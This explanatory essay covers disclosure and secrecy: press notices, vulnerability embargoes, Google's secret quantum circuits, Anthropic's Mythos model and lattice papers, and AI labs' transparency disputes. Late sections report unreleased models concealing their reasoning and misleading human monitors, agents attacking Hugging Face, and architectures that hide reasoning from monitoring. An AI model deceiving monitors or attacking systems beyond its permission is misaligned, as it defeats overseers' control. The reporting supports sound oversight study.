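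Parliament could not debate the policy because hardly anyone there knew about it. Britain held a general election in July 2024 while the leak was still secret. Luke Pollard, who had been the opposition's armed forces spokesman, told MPs in evidence published by Parliament that he first heard of the super-injunction when he became a minister. In the Defence Committee's *Afghan Data Breach and Resettlement Schemes* (2025), Larisa Brown of The Times said she had spoken to Afghans whose names might have been on the list but could not warn them. Sam Greenhill of the Daily Mail told the same committee that a ministerial statement in December 2024 mentioned some 90 Afghan families while officials in court were discussing about 40,000 people.

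The order ended because the government asked Paul Rimmer, a retired civil servant who had not been involved in the original decisions, to reassess the danger. He concluded in June 2025 that possession of the list was unlikely to change most people's risk substantially, because the Taliban already had so much other information. Chamberlain lifted the order on 15 July. MPs on the Defence Committee later heard evidence that the Taliban were still targeting Afghans linked to Britain, and they declined to treat Rimmer's review as conclusive.

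According to AfghanEvac's summary, the Defence Committee's *Shifting heaven and earth?* (2026) found that a short period of secrecy may have been justified, but that it lasted far too long. Greenhill thought the initial secrecy was right. If he and the other journalists had been bound only by their own promises, they could have reported the cost of the policy once it reached billions of pounds, while still protecting people's names. But if the danger was as great as officials feared, one careless outlet could have caused deaths.

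In court, a judge who was independent of the government repeatedly questioned officials about whether secrecy was still necessary, and he published his reasons afterwards. The notice system has no outside judge to do this. A 2015 review recommended an independent chair for the committee, but the government refused, fearing that this would turn an advisory body into one that settled disputes.

### Why editors mostly cooperated

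American and British editors received fairly narrow requests, and could often publish a story after leaving out a ship's position or an agent's name. The British rule against protecting officials from embarrassment also gives editors less reason to suspect a cover-up and distrust the advice. Journalists helped run both systems.

Price sent every American editor the same requests, so a newspaper that withheld a story had less reason than Joliot had in 1939 to fear that a rival would publish first. Most editors also wanted their country to win the war, so it is hard to tell how well the code would have worked in peacetime.

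Such a system can work with many publishers, as it did with America's 13,000 newspapers, but officials must be able to identify and reach them. Each newspaper had an owner, an address and readers who would disapprove if it endangered troops. A written list and a telephone number for advice would work for almost any number of publishers. The British committee's other strengths are harder to extend. Its media members can consent for the press only as long as most important publishers belong to the bodies that nominate them, and its letters stay confidential only if every recipient is trustworthy.

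Foreign publishers weaken the system even when British editors want to cooperate. The notices do not apply to information that is already widely available, so once a prominent foreign website has published a secret, the secretary has little basis for asking editors in Britain to withhold it.

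## Embargoes on software flaws and attacks on encryption

A newspaper that agrees to omit an airfield's name usually omits it permanently. Computer security researchers more often use an embargo, withholding a software flaw only until someone has had time to fix it, and they have a well-tested procedure for doing so. In 2026 Google and Anthropic withheld findings that fitted this procedure less well, because the fix would take years or there was nothing to fix.

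### How coordinated disclosure works

Security researchers used to disagree about whether to publish flaws at all. Some said that publication gives attackers instructions, while others said that it lets users protect themselves and pushes companies to make repairs. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, describe the compromise that most of the field reached, known as coordinated vulnerability disclosure. If Larch used it for the flaw in the water plants' control software, it would go through five steps:

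1. Larch privately sends the software maker enough detail to reproduce the flaw. If nobody answers, it can ask a coordinator for help, such as CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University.
2. The maker acknowledges the report and confirms that the flaw is real.
3. Larch sets a deadline, commonly 90 days after the report, and says that it will publish then even if there is no fix.
4. The maker writes a fix and sends it to customers.
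5. Larch publishes the details. According to Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, current best practice is to wait 30 days after the fix comes out, so that customers have time to install it.

The deadline matters because the maker pays for the fix while its customers suffer most of the harm from an attack. If Larch promised to stay silent until the maker was ready, the maker could put the work off for years. The threat to publish is believable because a researcher who wants credit would like to publish anyway. A deadline also makes Larch's silence easier to trust, since everyone knows when it will end.

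In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and two colleagues tested whether publicly disclosing a software flaw speeds up its repair. They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a public database of flaws, and compared how quickly companies released fixes before and after disclosure. Disclosure made a fix nearly two and a half times as likely at any given moment. For example, a company with a 1 per cent chance of releasing a fix each day would have a chance of about 2.5 per cent after disclosure, which would cut the average wait from 100 days to 40. Companies fixed severe flaws faster, and open-source developers were quicker than closed-source developers.

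The study measured what happened after disclosure, so it supports deadlines only indirectly, by assuming that companies that hurry to fix a flaw once it is public would also hurry to fix it before a deadline. Researchers also don't choose at random which flaws to publish, and the data come from before most devices updated automatically.

Publishing a fix can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. In 2006 Arora, Telang and Anand Nandkumar studied attacks on decoy computers and found that fixing a previously unknown flaw led to a spike in attacks on it. The 30-day wait in step 5 doesn't prevent this, though it keeps full instructions from less skilled attackers. The wait would also be too short for many water plants, which may install updates once a year.

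### Laws on reporting flaws

Coordinated disclosure is voluntary, but China made parts of it compulsory in 2021. Its rules require companies to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about them. Researchers generally may not publish a flaw before the maker has a fix, and they may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the maker.

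The rules give the government early knowledge of flaws, which it could help fix or use for spying. In 2023, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso reported for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, that the ministry shares its reports of flaws with bodies including China's main civilian intelligence service. This doesn't prove that the service uses the flaws in attacks, but foreign software makers have good reason to worry that the Chinese state will know about a flaw well before their customers do.

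The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products, is narrower. Since September 2026, it has required manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are already exploiting and severe security incidents affecting their products. They must send a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and, for an exploited flaw, a final report within 14 days of having a fix. The reports go to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the national team can delay passing on details that would be dangerous to spread.

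Larch's flaw would not trigger the European duty unless an attacker was using it. This limits how many reports of unfixed flaws the authorities hold at once, since a store of them would be a valuable target for hackers. But the authorities may hear of a flaw only after an attack. Neither law specifies what a researcher should do with a finding that no single manufacturer can repair.

### Google's secret circuits

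In 2025 Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google, found a way to carry out a quantum attack on elliptic-curve cryptography with about a tenth of the computing resources previously needed. This kind of cryptography protects Bitcoin and much of the internet. Each user has a public key, which anyone can see, and a private key. Ordinary computers can't feasibly work out the private key from the public one, but a large enough quantum computer could. No such machine exists yet, though Gidney thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance of one within years.

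Gidney had published similar improvements before, because people who plan defences need to know what resources an attack would require, but this time he met resistance. *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026) attributes the resistance to a worry that a quantum computer might arrive before some companies, especially hardware makers, had replaced their encryption, in which case publishing the method might help attackers more than defenders. A 90-day embargo would not have helped, because the repair meant changing systems all over the world.

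As a compromise, Google published the computing resources the attack would require in March 2026 but kept the method secret. Babbush and Neven, both of Google, estimated that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, could break a key in a few minutes. That is about a twentieth of the number in earlier estimates. They said Google had also consulted the US government. The team published a zero-knowledge proof to show that the claim was true without revealing the method.

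Trail of Bits, a security company, explains such proofs with a program that adds two secret numbers and prints the total. Someone who runs it on 2 and 3 can produce a proof that the program ran correctly and printed 5. Anyone can check the proof without learning whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

Google's secret input was a quantum circuit, a list of elementary operations for a quantum computer. The program simulated the circuit on 9,024 random inputs, checked every answer and counted the resources the circuit used. A circuit that failed on 1 per cent of inputs would have almost no chance of passing. One that failed on 1 input in 10,000 would pass about 41 per cent of the time, but the attack can tolerate rare failures. The program then printed upper limits on the number of qubits and Toffoli gates, the operations that largely determine how long an attack takes.

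Two weeks later Trail of Bits published a forged proof of an even better circuit. Keegan Ryan had found two mistakes in Google's program that he could exploit. He could make the simulator carry out an operation without counting it by giving the operation an invalid code number. He could also reset a qubit to zero by using it as both the input and the output of an operation. A real quantum circuit can't do this, because its operations must be reversible.

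| Circuit for one step of the attack | Qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Google, fewest qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Google, fewest gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Trail of Bits' forgery | 1,164 | 0 |
| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |

A count of zero gates would have made any expert suspicious, but Ryan could have chosen a believable number. Google's original checking software accepted the forgery. Google then corrected its code. The episode did not affect Google's scientific claims, but it showed that a zero-knowledge proof is only as reliable as the program behind it. Ryan could find the mistakes only because Google had published the simulator and good instructions for using it, so even this kind of secrecy requires a lot of openness.

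The secret lasted about two months. André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, published complete circuits that used about 11 per cent fewer Toffoli gates than Google's but slightly more qubits (Ivezic, 2026, *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*). He had worked from papers that Google's team had already published. The part of the attack that takes the most computation is a multiplication, and months earlier the team had described a better way to do it for a different purpose. Gidney says they knew that anyone could combine the two and did not expect the secret to last the year.

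Gidney congratulated Schrottenloher and gave three further reasons why he would not use such a proof again. Announcing a secret draws attention to it, and in a field as small as quantum computing that could multiply the number of people working on the problem by a hundred. Knowing that a solution exists also makes it easier to find, which is Bostrom's idea hazard. Finally, criminals and governments can learn from the proof exactly whom to threaten for the answer. He concluded, "We should just publish openly."

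Gidney has a strong case because he designed the circuits and had enjoyed trying the experiment. Replacing the encryption takes years. If it takes three and rediscovery takes two months on average, the rediscovery formula gives defenders only about a 5 per cent chance of finishing first. The secrecy also did little harm, since the resource estimates, which defenders most needed, were public from the start. But outsiders could not study how to improve the attack further until Schrottenloher's work appeared, and the people planning defences would want to know that too.

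A zero-knowledge proof might be more useful for a flaw that someone can fix quickly. Larch could use one to convince a sceptical water company that an attack works without sending the attack to hundreds of utilities. Trail of Bits points out that the proof would still not replace eventually publishing the details, because defenders learn from them.

### Claude Mythos Preview and its hashes

Anthropic faced a different problem in April 2026, because its new AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find software flaws faster than people could fix them. The company said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It decided not to sell the model to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it instead gave access to a group of companies that included Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organisations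 that maintain important software.

The embargo covered both the tool and the flaws it had found. Anthropic followed the usual procedure for the flaws. Contractors checked reports by hand before sending them to the software's maintainers, so that volunteers would not be overwhelmed by false alarms. Anthropic said that more than 99 per cent of the flaws were still unfixed when it announced the model, so it described only a few, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years.

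Anthropic published hashes for some of the others. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a document. Changing a single comma produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the document. Once a flaw is fixed, Anthropic can release its original description, and anyone can compute the hash again. If the two hashes match, Anthropic had that description when it published the first one. The hash serves the same purpose as the sealed, dated deposit that would let Larch delay publication and still claim credit, but without having to trust someone to keep the envelope.

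A hash reveals less than a zero-knowledge proof, because until Anthropic releases the document, outsiders can't tell whether it describes a dangerous flaw, a trivial one or no flaw at all. A company could also publish many hashes and later release only the documents that turned out well. Outsiders can partly guard against this by counting the hashes whose documents the company never releases.

The restricted release gave defenders the head start that Landolt and colleagues recommend, and Mozilla's 271 fixes to Firefox suggest that they used it. It also let Anthropic choose which defenders got access. A large company with its own security staff could start work at once, while the maker of Larch's water software might never have received an invitation. Such a firm would still benefit when others fixed the shared components it relied on, but nobody would be searching the firm's own code for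 flaws. The flaws had to become public eventually, but Anthropic faced no comparable deadline for making the model public.

By July Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to attack encryption methods themselves. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) describes improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages, and on a weakened version of AES, which encrypts much of the world's data. Neither attack affected a system in use, and Anthropic published both. NIST, which sets American encryption standards, then dropped HAWK from consideration, according to ACS's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?*. This was about as good an outcome as disclosure can have, because the weakness became known before anyone depended on HAWK.

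### The lattice papers

Anthropic's next cryptographic result concerned ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards that NIST published in 2024 to replace methods that quantum computers could break. Organisations had already begun to adopt them. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA signs messages. Both rely on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. They use structured lattices, which have extra mathematical regularity, to keep the keys small and the calculations fast.

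Unreleased Claude models found a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. Its running time grows more slowly with key size than that of earlier attacks, so it would be faster for large enough keys, but it is far slower at the sizes people use. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM told ITPro (*Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*) that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall well short of breaking the weakest versions of either standard.

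The attack is also less effective against the two standards because they get stronger by combining more blocks of a fixed size, 256, whereas the new algorithm gains its advantage when the blocks get bigger. The result therefore matters mainly as a warning. Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, while three accompanying papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones.

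On 16 November Anthropic sent drafts to several outside cryptographers, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption*. It also gave drafts to the US government. It published two weeks later, but in the meantime the secret leaked in pieces:

- On 26 November *Nature* ran a story speculating about a potentially devastating breakthrough, according to Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*.
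- On 27 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that a "major breakthrough in theoretical cryptanalysis" was coming, and that it would not endanger systems in use.
- On 29 November Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, posted a link to the website of a new Cryptography Incident Review Group. The site listed a forthcoming statement but not its subject. Weis then said that his post was not an announcement.
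- On 30 November Elon Musk, replying to a claim that an AI company might have broken RSA, the method behind much of the web's security, said he had "heard this from a few people". Germany's cybersecurity agency said its cryptographers were looking into the matter.

The same day, the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi said that he had obtained an advance copy and that the result was significant but had nothing to do with RSA. He posted a hash of the main paper's title so that he could prove it later. Within an hour another researcher, Michael Debono, produced a title that matched, according to Freedom Bunker's *Bitcoin Hit $58K On “AI Broke Encryption” Panic* (2026). A hash hides a text only if nobody can guess it. A computer can test millions of guesses a second, and an expert in the field can narrow down the likely words in a title. Kobeissi could have prevented this by adding a long random string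 to the title before computing the hash.

Bitcoin fell to $58,013 that afternoon, about 25 per cent below its price at the start of November. It had already been falling, so it is hard to say how much of this was due to the rumours. The attack did not apply to Bitcoin, which doesn't use lattices. Babbush and Neven had warned in March that a cryptocurrency's value depends on public confidence, so unfounded claims about attacks can do damage even when the encryption is sound.

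Anthropic published the four papers that evening. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports that the company also released the main claims in a form that a computer can check line by line. Unlike Google in its March proof, Anthropic hid nothing in these versions. Knodel notes that verifying a proof does not settle what the theorem means for security, which is a question for people who know how the standards work.

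### The Cryptography Incident Review Group

The new group tried to answer that question. Its 21 members came from universities, research institutions and companies, and served in a personal capacity. In *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, Otto (2026) found that the group's website did not explain how it would choose cases or publish findings, or whether it had any formal authority.

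It published an assessment on 30 November, the day the papers came out. It called the scale of computation needed for the attack "galactic" and advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the older methods with far less effort. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* adds that the group expected researchers to improve the attack soon. The group asked NIST to standardise a wider range of methods, even less efficient ones, and asked AI companies to work with other cryptographers.

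The group was fast and well qualified. Unlike the NSA, which reviewed papers in the 1980s, it had no codebreaking job that could compromise its advice. Its independence is harder to judge, because Anthropic chose which cryptographers received the drafts, and several of them were members of the group. The group reached the same conclusion as the company, but so did three reviewers who spoke anonymously to NPR, and anyone could check the published papers. The arrangement would face a harder test if a company disagreed with its reviewers about whether a result was dangerous.

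### Whether Anthropic should have waited

Critics thought Anthropic had caused unnecessary alarm. Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne, quoted by The Straits Times, said there was little reason to keep the result secret for so long when it had no immediate effect on online security. An embargo normally allows time for a repair, but nobody was making one. Kobeissi asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left it to people like him to reassure the public, according to The Block. Experts also told CNN that the lack of information had caused needless panic in boardrooms.

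The case for delay is that Anthropic needed the two weeks to find out whether the result was harmless. A new attack on a security standard may contain a mistake, or a small change may make it much more powerful. Ryan told the Wall Street Journal that such findings are hard to verify because the quantum computers they concern don't exist yet. If Anthropic had published without outside review, journalists could have first reported that AI had broken the next generation of encryption, and no independent group would have been ready to correct them. Knodel therefore mostly blames commentators who would not wait for the planned disclosure.

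Two weeks is short for checking four technical papers, so the delay seems reasonable. Anthropic's silence at the end of it was harder to justify. By 27 November Aaronson had told the public that a breakthrough was coming and that systems in use were safe. Anthropic could have confirmed both points and given a publication date. Rivals would have learned little they could use in three days, and the company would have had more authority than Aaronson to deny the rumour about RSA. Some people would still have speculated, as they did after Google announced its secret circuits, but they would have had less to speculate about.

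Anthropic had also told so many people about the lattice result that leaks were likely. Often only one company makes the software that contains a flaw, and it has every reason to keep the flaw quiet. But the lattice result interested a whole research field, and cryptographers had gathered at a workshop on lattices at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in mid-November. In such cases, a company should probably prepare a public statement before it sends out the first draft.

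### What the agencies said

Two days after the papers came out, the NSA, the White House's cyber office and the US civilian cybersecurity agency said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies did not think these posed "an immediate and widespread threat".

The NSA issued a separate, more urgent notice the same day. According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, it called the discoveries, together with advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat" and told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption. Both documents can be accurate, because a threat can be significant without being immediate or widespread, and spies may already be collecting encrypted messages to read years later. But a company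 deciding how quickly to act could find support in them for moving fast or for waiting.

The evidence suggested that the agencies did not mean Anthropic's papers, though many readers assumed they did. Matishak and Martin (2026) noted in *Feds* that the NSA referred to several companies and left the lattice standards unchanged in its guidance. The NSA told operators to remove other methods, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies, but did not say that anyone had broken them. It even suggested a longer version of RSA as a stopgap for systems that could not yet be upgraded.

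On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre largely settled the matter by saying that there had been a new and valid discovery about other algorithms in use, and that it was "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's work. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that he would not name the algorithms or say whether the attack needed a quantum computer. The centre had learned of the discovery from the Americans through classified channels.

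Bitcoin fell about 13 per cent that day, to as low as $50,926, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026). James Butterfill of the investment firm CoinShares attributed much of the selling to the NSA's warning.

The agencies may have had a good reason to say so little. If an attack works on an ordinary computer, naming the algorithm could show skilled attackers where to look, and the owners of affected systems may need months to replace them. But those owners can't prioritize replacing an algorithm that nobody has named. They could only follow the general advice to upgrade everything, which they had been hearing for years. Google had published a claim that outsiders could test, and Anthropic's silence ended after two weeks, but the agencies gave the public no proof, hash or publication date. When journalists asked Whitehouse who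 had made the discovery and why the details were secret, he said those were questions "for NSA".

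## What AI developers choose not to publish about capabilities

Google withheld its quantum circuits and Anthropic held back its lattice papers for two weeks, though no law required either company to do so. AI developers make similar decisions whenever they release a model, but these usually get much less attention. Developers also decide whether to mention the models they don't release.

### From GPT-2 to closed reports

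In February 2019 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-2, a model that could write several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI withheld the full trained model, warning that people could use it to mass-produce propaganda and misleading text. It released a small version first and larger ones over the following months, while watching for misuse. When Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview seven years later, The Blaze compared the two companies' warnings.

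Others caught up in about six months. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent Brown University graduates, released a model of the same size that they had trained with roughly $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 was probably too weak to do much damage, so its history is poor evidence of whether withholding a dangerous model would work. It does suggest that a developer that publishes a model's design can't delay others for long if training is cheap.

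The episode led to several proposals for publication norms. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, began asking authors to discuss the possible harms of their work. In 2021 the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies and universities, recommended that researchers consider the consequences early in a project and that conferences review risky papers separately. Their proponents assumed that researchers wanted to publish and might need a reason to hold back, but companies soon had a commercial reason to do so.

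OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, gave many test scores but left out the model's size, training data and architecture (how its calculations are arranged). It cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models as the reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason at the time, though he expected safety to become more important. OpenAI sold access to GPT-4 without publishing its design, whereas in 2019 it had published a model's design but withheld the model itself.

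Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) that the company's communications and lobbying staff increasingly influenced what it considered appropriate to publish. Cunningham, an economic researcher, later left with a similar complaint, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. OpenAI denied suppressing research and said it had expanded its economic work. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company should talk about hard subjects, but that it was also "an actor in the world" and people expected it to take responsibility for outcomes. He could have meant that OpenAI should work on a problem before publicising it, or that it should publicise less.

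### How little the Seoul commitments rule out

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024 come closest to a shared criterion for what to withhold. Signatories promise to be open about risk, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society.

Suppose Larch wants to withhold the results of a dangerous test, the architecture of a new model, and the fact that its engineers use a model far better than anything it sells. It can withhold the test results because they might help attackers. The promise's wording leaves it unclear whether the requirement of proportion applies to risk or only to commercial information. If it applies only to commercial information, even a tiny increase in risk is enough to justify withholding the results. The promise does not clearly cover the architecture, since it concerns risk management,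 not design. Larch should say something about how it assessed the risks of the in-house model, but it could argue that announcing the model would tip off its rivals.

The clause rules out secrecy whose only purpose is to avoid embarrassment, but a company can nearly always find a commercial reason as well, and no outsider weighs that reason. Belfield applies the requirement of proportion to one kind of information after another. For most of them he concludes that the drawbacks and benefits "must be weighed against one another", without saying which is greater. A company under commercial pressure will probably interpret the criterion in its own favour, since even a sympathetic expert often can't get an answer from it.

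### Telling someone before the public

Belfield's main proposal is more concrete. Before a large training run begins, the developer would tell the public or its home government:

- when training will start and end, and how much computing it will use
- what kinds of data it includes, such as biological sequences
- how capable the developer expects the model to be, and whether it may cross a risk threshold
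- how the developer will watch for surprises during training
- where the computers are, who owns them and how they are protected
- who will test the model, with what resources and for how long

This should take little effort, because a company planning such a run already has the information. Where details could help attackers, Belfield would have the company say publicly that its security met its commitments and tell only the government exactly what level of protection it had. He also expects fewer problems with competition law if companies tell the public or a government than if they tell only selected rivals.

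A company's figures for computing power, training time and amount of data are more useful when published alongside the capabilities it expects, because those figures roughly predict how capable a model will be. If a company announced an enormous training run but said it expected no new capabilities, outsiders would have reason to question it. This check works better for general ability than for specific dangerous capabilities, which can appear unexpectedly.

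A different proposal covers dangers that a company has already found. O’Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, adapt the embargo system for software flaws to AI capabilities that could cause serious harm but might also help defenders. Their scheme would work roughly as follows:

1. A developer or an independent researcher finds such a capability.
2. The finder reports it to a coordinator inside the US government, either voluntarily or because the law requires it.
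3. The coordinator passes noteworthy reports to defenders, including a group of agencies with a designated leader for that type of risk.
4. The defenders study the capability and prepare. Agencies might protect vulnerable systems, AI companies might add safeguards, and the companies that rent out computing might tighten their security.
5. The public learns of the capability later, when defenders have had as much time as possible.

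This would help with Larch's attack on water plants. Larch doesn't know who all the plant operators are, but a coordinator could send the report to the agencies that do. The scheme would help less with deciding when to publish, since no single fix removes a model's ability to attack other software.

The experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed also widely agreed that existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Companies afraid of penalties might report everything and swamp the coordinator, while others might report too little if they weren't sure the law protected them. The proposal would have strengthened the reporting rules in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

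### What companies publish in practice

The 2025 transparency index by Wan and colleagues is the broadest measure of current practice. Its yes-or-no indicators cover how a company built its main model, what the model can do and how people use it. Companies were most secretive about training data, computing and the effects of their models after release. The index counts every indicator equally, so a company could make up for hiding a dangerous test result by publishing something trivial. It also measures whether a company disclosed an item, which is easier to judge than whether the disclosure was complete.

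System cards, developers' reports on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards, are more directly relevant to danger. In 2025 several were late or missing. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its card about three weeks later, explaining that the first release was experimental. OpenAI published no card for GPT-4.1 because the company did not consider it a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and its card in August. All three companies had signed the Seoul commitments, but these set no deadline and did not require a system card for each release.

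Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) claimed in April that AI companies were becoming less transparent as their models became more powerful. The fall in the index's average score supports that claim up to 2025, but OpenAI has since published some information that companies used to guard closely.

### Models that the public never sees

A company can avoid publishing a system card by not releasing the model, which it may do for ordinary reasons. In late 2024 Anthropic quietly removed a promise to release Claude 3.5 Opus that year. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* describes two explanations. Bloomberg had reported that the model's timetable had slipped, amid disappointing results from large training runs across the industry. The research firm SemiAnalysis said instead that the model worked well and that Anthropic was using it to train a smaller one. That would have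 made commercial sense, because Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens (words or pieces of words) for its previous Opus model and $15 for the smaller Sonnet. Outsiders could not tell whether the model had failed or was proving valuable inside the company.

By November 2026, danger was the suspected reason for keeping some models unreleased. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, drew on more than two dozen sources to report that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI feared some unreleased models were too powerful ever to release. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* summarises the claims that some internal models had concealed how they reached their answers, or given misleading explanations that would satisfy human monitors, and that staff had found it difficult or even impossible to keep the systems under control in some tests.

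These claims are serious, but they come from anonymous employees, and readers cannot see the tests. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, some of the employees thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold models back even if that hurt the company, and added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

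If Anthropic is right about that, release is a poor trigger for disclosure, because a model can be dangerous while only its developer's staff are using it. The companies had also been selective about what they told the public. OpenAI had announced that an unreleased model had helped prove hundreds of mathematical results, and an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem. But much of what the public heard about how hard such models were to control came from unnamed employees.

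### The dispute over architecture

Companies are especially secretive about their models' architecture. Safety researchers want to discuss architecture because it affects whether people can follow a model's reasoning.

A standard language model passes its input through a series of perhaps 100 layers to produce the next token. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* explains that a harder problem may need more steps than this. A reasoning model therefore writes intermediate results on a scratchpad, reads them back in and continues. The scratchpad, or chain of thought, is mostly in ordinary language, so staff or monitoring software can check it for signs of misbehaviour. Investigators relied on it to work out how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026.

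In a design called recurrent depth, a group of layers feeds its output back into itself several times before the model writes anything. The intermediate results are lists of thousands of numbers, which researchers can't yet read reliably. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026) cites studies in which such designs matched standard ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing. Even a 50 per cent reduction could save $5 billion a year for a company that spent $10 billion running its models, and the company would lose that advantage if rivals copied the design. Hidden reasoning is also harder for rivals to use as training material.

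On 1 September 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra, which it released two days later. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if this was true, the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had limited the technique so that Astra's reasoning remained legible, and promised more details. Several experts worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the method and taking it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all.

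OpenAI said its ability to monitor Astra had "decreased" compared with the previous model, according to Mint's *Caution*. The architecture may not have been the cause. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) questions whether looping is connected with hidden chains of thought, and Pachocki expected monitoring to get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. Outsiders could not determine whether the architecture was responsible because OpenAI had published the result but not the design. They needed to know this to decide whether to oppose recurrent depth or look for a different problem.

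### The dismissal of three researchers

Some OpenAI employees wanted companies to agree on limits before opaque designs spread. This became a dispute about secrecy, according to a Wall Street Journal account carried by Mint. In the summer Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, proposed that companies avoid such designs. Mikita Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar proposal. Balesni says he removed company secrets from it and was authorised to discuss it with Greenblatt. Meanwhile, Balesni's colleague Tomek Korbak was working with METR on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR had hired Greenblatt as a contractor for that investigation.

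After The Information's article, OpenAI looked for the source of the leak. Its security staff questioned Balesni, Korbak and a third safety researcher, Jasmine Wang, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of the researchers had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal. A week later, around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

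OpenAI's research leaders said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the leaders said the investigation had found a breach "beyond what's outlined in the letter" that the researchers had published, but did not say what it was. They denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman added that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings.

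The researchers deny leaking confidential information. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it had fired him over how he communicated with METR. He pointed out that talking to METR was his job, and he believed the real reason was his warnings about monitoring. OpenAI told Wang that it had fired her for accessing an executive's email. She says the company gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and that she told the company herself that she had opened a sensitive message by mistake. Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to The Information.

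OpenAI holds the evidence that would show who is right. It may be staying silent to protect the privacy of its former staff or the details of its security, but its silence also prevents anyone else from testing its account. It had dismissed two other researchers with ties to its safety teams, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in 2024 (The Decoder, *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*). Those cases don't establish a pattern of retaliation, since safety researchers can leak secrets too.

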